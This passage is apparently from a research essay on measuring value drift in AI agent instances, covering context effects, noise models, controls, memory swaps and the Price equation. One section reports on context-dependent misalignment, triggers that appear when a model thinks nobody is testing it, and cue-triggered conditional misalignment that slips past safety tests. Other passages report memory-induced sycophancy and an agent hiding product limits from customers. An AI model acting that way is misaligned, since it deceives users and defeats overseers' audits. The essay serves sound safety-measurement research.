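| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
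| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Behaviour changed in every condition, but the changes did not always match those in stated positions. During persuasion, stated positions changed mostly in the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation continued. Reading moved stated positions towards the politics of the text. Research moved them less, perhaps because the research agent kept only short excerpts and summaries.

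A model that changes its position after an argument may still have had one before. People with settled values also respond to arguments, and different models often disagreed on the moral dilemmas used. The reading results are better evidence for the sceptics, since masking the most relevant sentences usually left Grok 4's shift in place. But none of these results shows lasting change, because Geng and colleagues tested the models immediately, with the debate or text still in context.

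Values may not become more settled as models improve. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng writes that more capable models often shifted more, which suggests that they absorb more of what they read. The finding that preferences become more coherent as models grow could still be correct, because a capable model might rank outcomes very consistently within each context and also adjust its ranking more when the context changes.

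### Consistent wording and changing contexts

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) is the best-known reply to an older sceptical view that models' answers are too erratic to express any values. Moore, Deshpande and Yang used GPT-4 to help write roughly 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared a model's answers to paraphrases of a question, to related questions on the same topic, to multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and to versions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Their measure of inconsistency, a variant of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when the answers have the same distribution and about 0.46 when a model switches completely between support and opposition.

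Moore and colleagues found that large models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, were about as consistent as 165 human participants, or more so. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. The researchers treat consistency as necessary for having a value, and their results make it hard to argue that the models' answers are just noise.

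The four comparisons do not answer the worry about contexts, because none of them changes what the model was doing before the question. The agent in the earlier example might give ratings of 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 to three wordings after reviewing code, and 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 after drafting sales messages. It would pass a paraphrase test in both contexts, even though its ratings differed by four points between them. A sceptic expects this pattern, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found a similar one, in which changing the task affected choices far more than rewording the prompt did.

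Training may affect the two kinds of consistency differently. Moore and colleagues found that models without chat or instruction training were more consistent, whereas Kovač and colleagues found that such training made a model's ordering of values steadier across conversations. The studies used different questions and measures, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Some of what looks like unsettled values may also come from testing with a questionnaire. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt changed scores on the 40-item values questionnaire by an average of 9.3%, but changed decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5%.

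To refute the sceptics, a researcher would have to show that priorities survive a change of task. The broad ordering of outcomes in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* did survive, so the claim that everything depends on context is false for the models in that paper. But a sceptic about single instances can reply that whatever survives every change of context probably comes from the weights, which all instances share, and so belongs to the model. An instance can have values of its own only if something it carries from one task to the next, such as its memory, makes its choices differ from those of a fresh instance in the same situations.

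### Misalignment in some contexts only

AI companies face the same question when they assess whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) distinguishes two ways Claude Opus 4.6 could be misaligned. A model with coherent misaligned goals would pursue them across a wide range of interactions and take care to hide them. A model with context-dependent misalignment would adopt a dangerous goal in a narrow set of situations and do nothing to advance or conceal it elsewhere. Anthropic considered coherent misaligned goals very unlikely. It called its case against context-dependent misalignment somewhat weaker, because that case depends more on which scenarios the company tested.

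In an April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a spectrum that runs from a single consistent agent behind most of the model's actions to misaligned behaviour that one prompt occasionally sets off. A rough measure of a model's position is the fraction of all possible inputs on which researchers would find misaligned computation if they could read its internals perfectly. This is close to the sceptics' picture, in which a model's aims are spread over contexts. Anthropic expects its audits to reveal less about misalignment that appears only on occasional prompts, so it relies more on monitoring real use inside the company to detect it.

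By August, Anthropic was using "pervasive" for misalignment that occurs over a broad range of inputs. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post reviewing the August report, says the company now defines misalignment as a property of a specific computation in a given context. The post objects that a rare context could still be dangerous, since the trigger could be a model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a situation where it has a lot to gain. Anthropic partly concedes this in its April update, where it says there may be some reason to expect misalignment to appear where the opportunities are good.

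Researchers can produce such triggers deliberately. Qureshi, summarising a podcast episode about Owain Evans's research, describes "conditional misalignment", in which a model passes standard safety tests but misbehaves when a cue appears, such as a mention of the sea.

A random sample of tasks is a poor way to find a rare trigger. If one task in 10,000 contains it, a sample of 300 tasks will miss it 97% of the time, and a researcher would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A study of drift should therefore add tests of dangerous situations, such as access to passwords or a lapse in monitoring, and report their results separately from the average over ordinary tasks.

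### Holding the contexts constant

The sceptical view changes what a study of drift should measure, but drift can still be measured. An instance has changed if it responds differently to the same range of situations, whether or not it ever had one settled set of values. The researcher therefore needs to fix a distribution of contexts, sample from it at each wave, and count only changes in the responses as drift.

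Let m(i,t,c) be the true score of instance i at wave t in context c, and let w(c) be the share of each context in the chosen distribution. The instance's overall score is

V(i,t) = Σ_c w(c) m(i,t,c)

Drift in this score is V(i,2) − V(i,1), with the same w(c) at both waves. If the researcher instead uses whatever contexts the instance happens to be in, the shares may change from w₁ to w₂. The observed change then has two parts:

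Σ_c w₁(c) [m(i,2,c) − m(i,1,c)] + Σ_c [w₂(c) − w₁(c)] m(i,2,c)

The first part is the change in responses, and the second is the effect of the changed mix of contexts.

Suppose the agent from the earlier example spends 70% of its time reviewing code and 30% drafting sales messages. The researcher copies its saved state at random moments and asks each copy about candour, with the current task still in context. The table gives one set of results for wave 1 and three possible sets for wave 2.

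| | Score after code | Score after sales | Share of code | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 8 | 4 | 70% | 6.8 |
| Wave 2, only the mix changes | 8 | 4 | 40% | 5.6 |
| Wave 2, only the responses change | 7 | 3 | 70% | 5.8 |
| Wave 2, both change | 7 | 3 | 95% | 6.8 |

When only the mix of situations changes, the average falls by 1.2 points, although the agent would answer as it did before in either situation. The average falls by less, 1.0 points, when the agent really has become less candid. In the last row, the agent is less candid in both situations, but the extra code review hides the change completely.

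Fresh-instance controls will expose the false alarm only if they receive the same tasks as the agent. A control with an empty context would probably score the same at both waves, making the agent's 1.2-point drop look like an effect of its experience. If the control also spends 40% of the test on code and 60% on sales, its average will drop too, and the researcher will see that the tasks are the cause.

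The choice of shares affects the result whenever responses change in some contexts but not in others. If candour after sales work falls from 4 to 2 and candour after code review stays at 8, the drift is −0.6 with the wave 1 shares and −1.2 with shares of 60% for sales work and 40% for code review. Both figures are correct, but a researcher who chooses the shares after seeing the scores can influence the size of the measured drift. It is better to set the shares in advance, perhaps from records of the agents' work, and to report the scores for each context. Those scores can also reveal changes that cancel out in the average. If the two tasks have equal shares and the scores after code review and sales work move from 8 and 4 to 9 and 3, the average stays at 6 even though the agent's candour now depends more on the task it has just done.

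Giving a model no task is also a choice of context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, all five models favoured richer, mostly Western countries more without a task than on average across the contexts. A survey without a task would have recorded one end of each model's range, and could miss a change that appears only when a model is working on a task.

The researcher can reuse the same contexts at every wave or draw new ones. Suppose an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across contexts, and each wave uses 25 new contexts. Even if the agent hasn't changed, its average will differ between two waves by more than 1.1 points about 5% of the time. Reusing the same 25 contexts removes this error, though the result may depend on those particular contexts. A mixed design could repeat most contexts and replace a few at each wave.

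Value drift, as defined here, is a lasting change in the priorities that guide choices. Notes that an agent reads before every task can cause such a change, so memory should count as part of the instance. A strict sceptic could disagree and say that memory is only more context, so an agent whose notes have changed has not itself changed. To measure drift under the definition used here, the researcher should hold the tasks constant and let each agent keep its own memory. Suppose an agent writes in its notes that customers buy more when it leaves out a product's limits, and its candour after code review then falls from 8 to 6. The tasks cannot have caused the fall, because they stayed the same. Restoring the earlier notes and repeating the test would show whether the new notes caused it.

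## Telling sampling noise from lasting change

An instance's scores can change between waves even when its tasks and priorities stay the same. Chance affects each answer separately, while a new judge model or a change on the company's servers can affect every answer in a wave. Testing more instances averages out the chance differences, but not an error that all the instances share.

### Where the variance comes from

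Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, treats a score as one draw from all the scores that a researcher could have obtained with other wordings, judges or occasions. It provides methods for estimating how much each of these contributes to the variance. Suppose that nothing in a population has drifted. A simple model of the scores is then

y(i,t,v,k) = μ + a(i) + b(t) + p(v) + q(i,v) + e(i,t,v,k)

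Here μ is the overall average, and a(i) is the difference between instance i's true score and that average. The shared wave error, b(t), moves every instance's score at wave t by the same amount. Wording v has an effect p(v) on all instances and an additional effect q(i,v) on instance i. The last term, e, is the random variation between repetitions.

If N instances answer V wordings R times each, the variance of the population's average at one wave is

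σ²(b) + σ²(p)/V + σ²(a)/N + σ²(q)/(NV) + σ²(e)/(NVR)

More repetitions reduce only the last term, and more instances reduce the last three. Neither reduces the shared wave error, because each wave contains only one draw of it.

A researcher can estimate most of these variances from a pilot study in which, for example, 50 instances answer five wordings four times each. Estimating the shared wave error takes many rounds of testing on instances that can't have changed, such as the new chats that Vasilyev tested twice a day.

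Ignoring a shared error can make a large study more misleading than a small one. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers, using five wordings of the instructions. Messing calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and wording. With 2,000 pairs, these intervals contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the extra pairs had narrowed them around one judge's result instead of that average.

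The largest source of error depends on the test. In a set of safety ratings, Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and wording on its own for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. If a company retires a judge model during a study of drift, researchers can use a replacement judge to rescore the saved answers from earlier waves.

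### Noise compared with differences between models

Wording matters much more in some value surveys. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, on subjects such as trust, national pride and abortion. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

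The first term, σ_seed, is the standard deviation (SD) of the model's answers over ten runs with different random seeds. The second, σ_prompt, is the SD over 30 system prompts, which combined three tones with ten ways of describing the respondent. The denominator is the SD of the 12 models' average answers to the question. For example, if σ_seed is 0.3 points, σ_prompt is 0.6 and the denominator is 1.0, the ratio is 0.9. A ratio above 1 means the noise exceeds the typical difference between models.

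Across the 117 pairs of model and question, the ratio had a median of 0.87 and a maximum of 5.56, and it was above 1 for 49 pairs. Three further pairs had no ratio because the models refused to answer. Nguyen and Ahmad also placed the models on a map of national cultures whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11.

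A low ratio for a question did not mean that every model answered it consistently. The median ratio for the question on whether homosexuality is justifiable was 0.57, largely because several models always gave the highest rating. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of 29 other prompts.

These ratios are both too pessimistic and too optimistic as a guide to drift. They are too pessimistic because a study of drift can use the same prompts at every wave. If Mistral-7B receives the combative prompt both times, the effect of tone cancels out. Tone would still matter if the company made its agents' system prompts friendlier between waves. Adding the two standard deviations also overstates the noise if the two sources are independent. In the example above, 0.3 and 0.6 would then combine to 0.67 rather than 0.9.

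The ratios are too optimistic because the denominator is the spread between different models, and instances of one model probably differ much less. If their spread were a tenth as large and the noise stayed the same, the median ratio would be 8.7. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) makes a closer comparison by giving the same model five personas. In most of its tests on 13 small open-weight models, equivalent rewordings changed the answers more than switching personas did. The gap narrowed in larger models but persisted at 14 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

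### What a thousand instances can show

Suppose the true scores of a population's instances have an SD of 0.3 points, and repeated answers from one instance have an SD of 1.0. A researcher draws a new random sample of 1,000 instances at each of two waves and asks each instance the same question four times. The population's average changes by 0.1 points.

Averaging four answers reduces the variance from repetition from 1.0 to 0.25. Adding the between-instance variance of 0.09 gives 0.34 for one instance's average, and 0.00034 for the average of 1,000 instances. The change between waves is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is twice that, 0.00068, and its standard error is the square root, about 0.026. The shift of 0.1 is 3.8 standard errors, far more than chance would usually produce.

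Now suppose the researcher has scores from only one instance, and they also change by 0.1. Differences between instances no longer matter, because the researcher is comparing the instance with itself. But the variance of the change is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the standard error is 0.71. The shift is only 0.14 standard errors, so it is no evidence of change.

A shared wave error with an SD of 0.1 would undermine the population result too. It would add 0.01 to the variance at each wave, bringing the total to 0.02068.

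| What the researcher tests | Standard error of the change | Size of a 0.1 shift, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 instances, no shared error | 0.026 | 3.8 |
| One instance, no shared error | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 instances, shared error of SD 0.1 | 0.144 | 0.70 |
| 1,000,000 instances, shared error of SD 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.71 |

Changing the wordings between waves can easily produce an error of this size. If the effect of wording has an SD of 0.3 and the researcher writes nine new wordings for each wave, their average effect will have an SD of 0.3/√9, or 0.1. Using the same nine wordings at both waves removes this error, as long as each wording keeps the same effect.

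How the researcher divides the answers among instances also affects the standard error. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns against pseudoreplication, which means treating related observations as independent. Suppose the researcher collects 4,000 answers per wave, 400 from each of ten instances, and uses different instances in each wave. A formula that treats all the answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.023 for the change, but the correct figure is 0.136, almost six times as large. Lin recommends reporting the number of instances and the intraclass correlation so readers can check for this mistake.

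With enough repetitions, a researcher can study a single instance. In this example, the researcher would need about 1,570 answers per wave for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1. At four cents per questionnaire, that is about 60 dollars per wave, although a long memory would raise the cost. The repetitions would not remove an error shared by the whole wave. Checking many instances one by one also causes false alarms. If none of 1,000 instances has changed, about 50 will still show a change at the 5% level. The researcher can test those 50 again with new repetitions, and only two or three are likely to be significant a second time.

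Ranks are less vulnerable to shared errors, because an error that moves every score equally leaves the order unchanged. But they require a reliable score for each instance. In the example, real differences between instances account for 0.09/0.34, or 26%, of the variance in the four-answer averages. An instance that scores 1.0 above average at wave 1 is therefore expected to score only about 0.26 above average at wave 2, even if it hasn't changed. If a researcher followed up the most extreme instances, most would appear to return to normal. Raising that share of the variance from 26% to 80% would take about 45 answers per instance.

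Estimates of reliability can be very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines whether models would still rank in the same order on safety tests if researchers changed the tests or the scaffold, the software around the model. Its generalizability coefficient, which would be 1 if the scores reflected only stable differences between models, is 0.25, but with only five models the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88. A pilot study with five instances would have the same problem, however many questions each instance answered.

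### Fresh instances as controls

If the weights are frozen, a fresh instance can't have drifted, because it has no history. Apart from chance, any change in its score must come from the test or from the serving system, the hardware and software that run the model. The researcher can therefore subtract the change in fresh instances from the change in working ones. Economists call this a difference-in-differences:

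Drift = [W(2) − W(1)] − [F(2) − F(1)]

W(t) is the average score of the working instances at wave t, and F(t) is the average score of the fresh ones. Suppose W for candour falls from 6.4 to 5.9, while F falls from 6.6 to 6.2. The estimated drift is the change in W minus the change in F, or −0.5 − (−0.4) = −0.1. Most of the fall in W came from the test or the serving system. The working instances already scored 0.2 below the fresh ones at wave 1, so their experience had probably affected them before the study began.

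The subtraction removes the shared wave error but adds some sampling noise. In the example with 1,000 working instances, the researcher could collect another 4,000 answers from fresh instances at each wave. Fresh instances with the same prompt have no between-instance variance, so these answers add only 2 × 1/4,000, or 0.0005, to the variance of the change. The standard error becomes 0.034, so a drift of 0.1 is 2.9 standard errors instead of 0.7.

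This works only if the error affects both groups equally. Suppose the company shortens the part of each memory file that its software puts into the context. Fresh instances have no memories to lose, but the working instances' answers may change, and the formula would count that change as an effect of their experience. A control group with neutral memories of the same length, like those in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, would help to reveal the problem. The method can also fail on a fixed scale, because an error that raises other instances' scores can't raise those of fresh instances that already score 10 out of 10.

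### Resetting and swapping memories

Controls can show that experience changed an instance, but not which part of it holds the change. To find out, a researcher can copy the instance, restore one part to its earlier state and repeat the test. When the weights are frozen, restoring the instructions while keeping the memory, or the reverse, is more informative than erasing all memory and context, which just produces a fresh instance.

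*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tried this with an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini. Before each task, the agent read a description of itself that originally called for careful reasoning. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, and let the agent save memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. The agent then advised on five difficult situations, such as a suspicious payment, and a judge model rated how strongly its answers showed the new decisive style. The rating was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, and 7.0 with the new description and the memories. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, the rating fell only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

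This is good evidence that editing the visible instructions may not undo a change, at least for one older model on five tasks. It is weaker evidence that the agent's priorities changed, because the experiment had no group with neutral memories, and the saved memories may have changed the agent's beliefs about what users wanted rather than its aims.

Swapping memories between instances tests whether the memories' specific content matters. *PersistBench* (2026) measures how often a memory of the user makes a model sycophantic, agreeing with the user when it shouldn't. With the original memories, models failed in 59% to 100% of a sample of cases. The failure rates fell sharply when the researchers replaced these memories with ones from other randomly chosen cases, so the mere presence of memories was not the main cause of the failures.

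Alisch and colleagues also compared memory with persona instructions in a larger set of swaps than the one described earlier. Swapping either one across twenty pairs of agents moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the donor, and memory had a slightly larger effect. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they are not separate shares of an agent's character, and some of the same behaviour could apparently come from either source.

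A researcher could give a fresh instance the memory of an agent that has become less candid. If the fresh instance also becomes less candid, the memory is enough to cause the change. The researcher could then divide the memory into, say, notes about customers and notes about the agent itself, and test each part alone. If neither part alone makes a fresh instance less candid, the change depends on the combination.

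### Archived copies when the weights change

A fresh instance is no longer an unchanged control after the developer updates the weights. Suppose that an update took place between the two waves in the earlier example, where the fresh instances' candour fell from 6.6 to 6.2. The fall could come from the test or from the new weights. To separate them, the developer can keep an archived copy of the old weights and run fresh instances of it at wave 2 as well. If these score 6.5, the working instances' total change of −0.5 has three parts:

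| Source | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Test or serving system | 6.5 − 6.6 | −0.1 |
| New weights | 6.2 − 6.5 | −0.3 |
| Experience | (5.9 − 6.4) − (6.2 − 6.6) | −0.1 |

The change due to the new weights is as real as the change due to experience, since the working instances use those weights for their tasks. A difference-in-differences with ordinary fresh instances would have subtracted the change due to the weights along with the error in the test. Splitting the total change between weights and experience is only approximate, because the same memories may have a different effect under the new weights. The developer can check for this by running the agents' current memories on both the old and new weights.

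*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) compares how a model performs on later tasks after taking over another model's history of several sessions with how it performs when continuing its own. The researchers repeat the comparison using only cases in which both models had the same successes and failures on the earlier tasks, so that a more successful history can't explain the difference. The study measures performance, but a study of values could use the same design.

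Researchers can also archive whole instances. Alisch and colleagues saved every agent's state at eleven points over 65 simulated hours and tested copies of the saved states. A developer who has the old weights and software can also test an agent's January and June states on the same day. If the developer mixes the two sets of trials in random order, the shared wave error affects both equally and cancels out of the comparison.

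In the example with 1,000 instances, suppose the researcher tests the old and new states of the same instances in this way, and every true score has shifted by 0.1. The differences between instances also cancel out, so the shift is about 4.5 standard errors. The method is less reliable when an agent's behaviour depends on something the archive can't restore, such as a website that has changed since January.

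### Separating noise from change with three waves

Sometimes a researcher has only one answer per instance at each wave, perhaps because an earlier study didn't save the instances' states. In 1969, the sociologist David Heise published a method for separating noise from change in such data, provided there are at least three waves. It works because real change accumulates over time, while random error does not. Scores from waves 1 and 3 contain no more random error than scores from waves 1 and 2, but the true scores have had longer to change by wave 3.

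Let r12 be the correlation across instances between their scores at waves 1 and 2, and define r23 and r13 in the same way. Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between instances. Heise assumed that it is the same at every wave. If s12 and s23 are the correlations between true scores at successive waves, then

r12 = ρ × s12

r23 = ρ × s23

r13 = ρ × s12 × s23

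Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

ρ = r12 × r23 / r13

For example, if r12 and r23 are both 0.72 and r13 is 0.648, the reliability is 0.5184/0.648, or 0.80. Stability over each interval is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. A researcher who looked only at the correlation of 0.72 would greatly overestimate how much the instances' ranks had changed. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) applies the formula to three waves of a survey of Americans, about ten years apart. For neuroticism, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.80 between adjacent waves and 0.72 between the first and last. These imply a reliability of 0.87 and a stability of 0.83 over twenty years.

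The third equation requires wave 1 scores to affect wave 3 scores only through wave 2. An agent that switches to sales work for wave 2 and then returns to its old job may violate this assumption, because its scores at waves 1 and 3 will be unusually similar. If many agents did so and r13 rose to 0.72, the formula would give a reliability of 0.72 and a perfect stability of 1.0, counting the temporary change as noise. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor violations can bias the estimate considerably. According to Replication Index, three waves are not enough to test the assumption.

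The method also misses any shift that affects all instances equally, because adding the same number to every score leaves the correlations unchanged. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, give an example from the General Social Survey (GSS), which interviewed the same American adults in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The share with hardly any confidence in banks and financial institutions rose from 15% to 23% and then 42%. Yet the average stability was 0.72, because people's positions relative to one another changed only moderately.

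The formula fails differently when instances are nearly identical. If their true scores have an SD of 0.3 and each instance gives one answer each time, the reliability is only 0.083. With a stability of 0.90, r12 and r23 should be about 0.074 and r13 about 0.067. But with 1,000 instances, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.032. If r13 were two standard errors too low, at 0.0036, the formula would give an impossible reliability of about 1.5. Hout and Hastings found an even more extreme case, a question with an estimated reliability of 10.0. It asked about confidence in the people running the executive branch, and the 2008 election had replaced them. Answers from 2006 and 2010 were therefore almost uncorrelated, so the formula divided by a number close to zero.

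Researchers who can repeat a test from a saved state don't need Heise's method to estimate sampling noise, but comparing the two estimates shows how much of the variance comes from passing influences. Repetitions from one saved state all share whatever the agent was doing that day, so they treat a passing influence as a real difference between instances, while Heise's method treats it as error if it has gone by the next wave. If repetitions give a reliability of 0.90 and Heise's method gives 0.80, about 10% of the variance comes from chance and another 10% from influences that were real at the time but didn't last.

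### Settled dispositions or active updating

Heise's method assumes that changes in true scores carry over to the next wave. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, developed a test of whether they do by comparing two models of how people's opinions change. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, and their answers depart from it only temporarily. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one, so a change becomes part of the new baseline.

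The two accounts make different predictions about a third wave. Suppose an agent's candour is 8 at wave 1 and 6 at wave 2. If its disposition is settled, both scores are equally good evidence of its baseline, and the best prediction for wave 3 is their average, 7. If the agent has updated, the best prediction is 6. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

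The symbols y₁, y₂ and y₃ are one respondent's scores at the three waves, and E is the expected value. The parameter β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one, and φ is the relative weight of wave 2. When φ is 0.5, the wave 1 and wave 2 answers are equally informative, as the settled dispositions model predicts. The closer φ is to 1, the stronger the evidence of updating.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 GSS questions, using interviews with the same people over four years. They found no evidence of updating for 75 questions, and most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman should be able to obtain a legal abortion after rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have given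 the same answer at waves 2 and 3, because the temporary answer was equally likely to have been the first or the second. The actual number was 147. Kiley and Vaisey take the excess of 18 people as the evidence for lasting change. If everyone who changed for good kept the new answer, the number of lasting changes would be nearer 37, which is less than 2% of the sample.

Among the exceptions, opinions on gay rights showed updating at a time when prominent politicians were changing their positions. For confidence in the executive branch, φ was 0.95 among people interviewed before and after the 2008 election, but 0.57 in a later group interviewed only while Obama was president. On several questions, people under 30 updated more than older people.

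Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the analysis with a method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They analysed each question separately in each of three groups of respondents, which gave 536 data sets. The settled model fitted better in 71% of these and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in all three groups for only three questions. One was whether there was a gun in the respondent's home, which is reassuring about the method because changes in gun ownership usually last.

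Other researchers doubt that adults change so little. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that the earlier conclusion relied on short studies, and that longer ones provide growing evidence of change after major life events. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes much of the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that neither of their methods can show what share of people made lasting changes.

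The design of an instance's memory affects which account is more plausible. An agent that starts every task with the same notes should return to its baseline after an unusual day. A note that the agent saves and rereads is more like the gun, because its influence can continue until someone deletes it. The researcher could estimate φ separately for agents that can write to their memory and agents that can only read a fixed file. A higher φ in the first group would suggest that saved notes make changes last. Fresh instances can't serve as the comparison group because they all have the same true score. Their earlier scores can't be used to predict later ones, so β is zero and φ has no meaning.

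Noise pulls φ towards 0.5, so the researcher should average many repetitions at each wave. In the example of Heise's method, all real change carried over from one wave to the next, so φ would be 1 without measurement error. With a reliability of 0.80, the correlations of 0.72, 0.72 and 0.648 give a φ of only 0.66. If dispositions had been settled, r13 would also have been 0.72, and φ would have been 0.5. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires detecting the difference between an r13 of 0.648 and one of 0.72. That difference would be clear with 1,000 instances, where each correlation has a standard error of less than 0.02, but with 50 instances the standard error is about 0.07 to 0.08, as large as the difference.

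This test also can't detect a uniform shift, because the constant α absorbs it. If all the agents became more cautious by the same amount, the researcher could detect the change only by comparing averages, with suitable controls. A few large, lasting changes can raise φ even when most agents return to their baselines, so the researcher should also look at individual scores.

The test works best when lasting changes are rare. If most agents undergo a lasting change between every pair of waves, their scores become hard to predict, and updating looks much like a settled disposition with a lot of noise. This could easily happen in monthly surveys of agents that rewrite their notes every day. Survey researchers can't go back and interview people between waves, but a developer who saved the agents' states daily can test any of them later. If φ is close to 0.5 in the monthly data, the developer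 could test the states from three successive days to see whether changes last at least that long.

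## How a population can shift while its members look stable

A researcher may test every instance twice and find no change beyond chance in any of them, even though the population's average has moved. Each instance may have changed too little for the tests to detect, or the company running them may have copied some instances and shut down others. Instances that interact can also lead one another to positions that none of them would take alone.

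### Three routes to the same average

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and a researcher scores each one's willingness to take risks with customers' money from 0 to 1. At wave 1, 90 agents score 0.2 and ten score 0.8, so the average is 0.26. At wave 2 the average is 0.35. Every agent may have moved up by 0.09, or 15 of the cautious agents may have jumped from 0.2 to 0.8. Or the agents may not have changed at all, and the company may have made two extra copies of each risk-taker, memories included, because it liked their results.

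| | Every agent moves slightly | A few agents move far | The company copies some agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at wave 2 | 90 at 0.29, 10 at 0.89 | 75 at 0.2, 25 at 0.8 | 90 at 0.2, 30 at 0.8 |
| Average score | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviation (0.18 at wave 1) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Share of original agents that changed | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Average change in the original agents | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
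| Rank correlation between waves | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |

A uniform shift may be too small to detect in any one agent but still show clearly in the average, as in the earlier example with 1,000 instances. It also leaves the standard deviation at 0.18, so the spread shows whether all the agents moved together. The spread can't distinguish a few large changes from copying, because both leave a quarter of the agents at 0.8 and the rest at 0.2. To tell these apart, the researcher has to know which instance at wave 2 continues which instance at wave 1, so the company should log every copy it makes and the original it came from.

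### The Price equation

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates change within individuals from the effect of some individuals leaving more descendants than others. It applies equally well to copies of an AI agent. Let m(i) be instance i's true score at wave 1, and let n(i) be the number of instances at wave 2 that come from it. An instance that simply keeps running has n = 1. If the company also makes two extra copies, n = 3, and if it shuts the instance down, n = 0. Let d(i) be the average score of the instances that come from i, minus m(i). Then

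M(2) − M(1) = Cov[n(i)/n̄, m(i)] + E[n(i) d(i)]/n̄

Here n̄ is the average of n(i), and E is the average over the wave 1 instances. Cov is the covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. The covariance term is positive when instances with high scores leave more copies. The other term is the average change in score from originals to their successors, weighted by each original's number of successors.

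In the copying example, ten agents have n = 3 and 90 have n = 1, so n̄ is 1.2. Dividing by n̄ gives 2.5 for each risk-taker and 0.833 for each cautious agent. The covariance is

(0.1 × 2.5 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.833 × 0.2) − (1 × 0.26) = 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.26 = 0.09

No agent's score changed, so d(i) is zero for every agent and the second term is zero. The entire rise from 0.26 to 0.35 comes from copying. In the other two examples every agent has n = 1, so the covariance is zero and the whole rise comes from changes within agents.

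Both can happen at once. If the thirty risk-takers at wave 2 have each become slightly more cautious and score 0.7, the second term is (0.1 × 3 × −0.1)/1.2, or −0.025, and the population average rises only to 0.325. A researcher who followed the original 100 agents would see their average fall from 0.26 to 0.25, while the population as a whole became more willing to take risks.

The equation is true by arithmetic, so it can't show why the company copied some agents more than others. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, point out that something else may cause both a trait and the number of descendants. The company might have copied the ten agents because they worked in sales, where demand was growing, without caring about their attitude to risk. The average would rise by the same 0.09. But if demand later shifted to a department with cautious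 agents, copying would start to lower the average. A researcher who thought the company preferred risk-takers would not expect this.

Okasha and Otsuka also show that the effects of the two causes need not add up to the total change. In the earlier case where the risk-takers fell to 0.7, the average rose by 0.065. If the company had made no extra copies, the average would have fallen by 0.01, so copying made a difference of 0.075. If no agent had changed, the average would have risen by 0.09, so individual change made a difference of −0.025. These add up to 0.05 instead of 0.065 because the agents that became more cautious were also the ones with extra copies. Claims such as "80% of the shift came from copying" are therefore reliable only when copying and individual change are unrelated.

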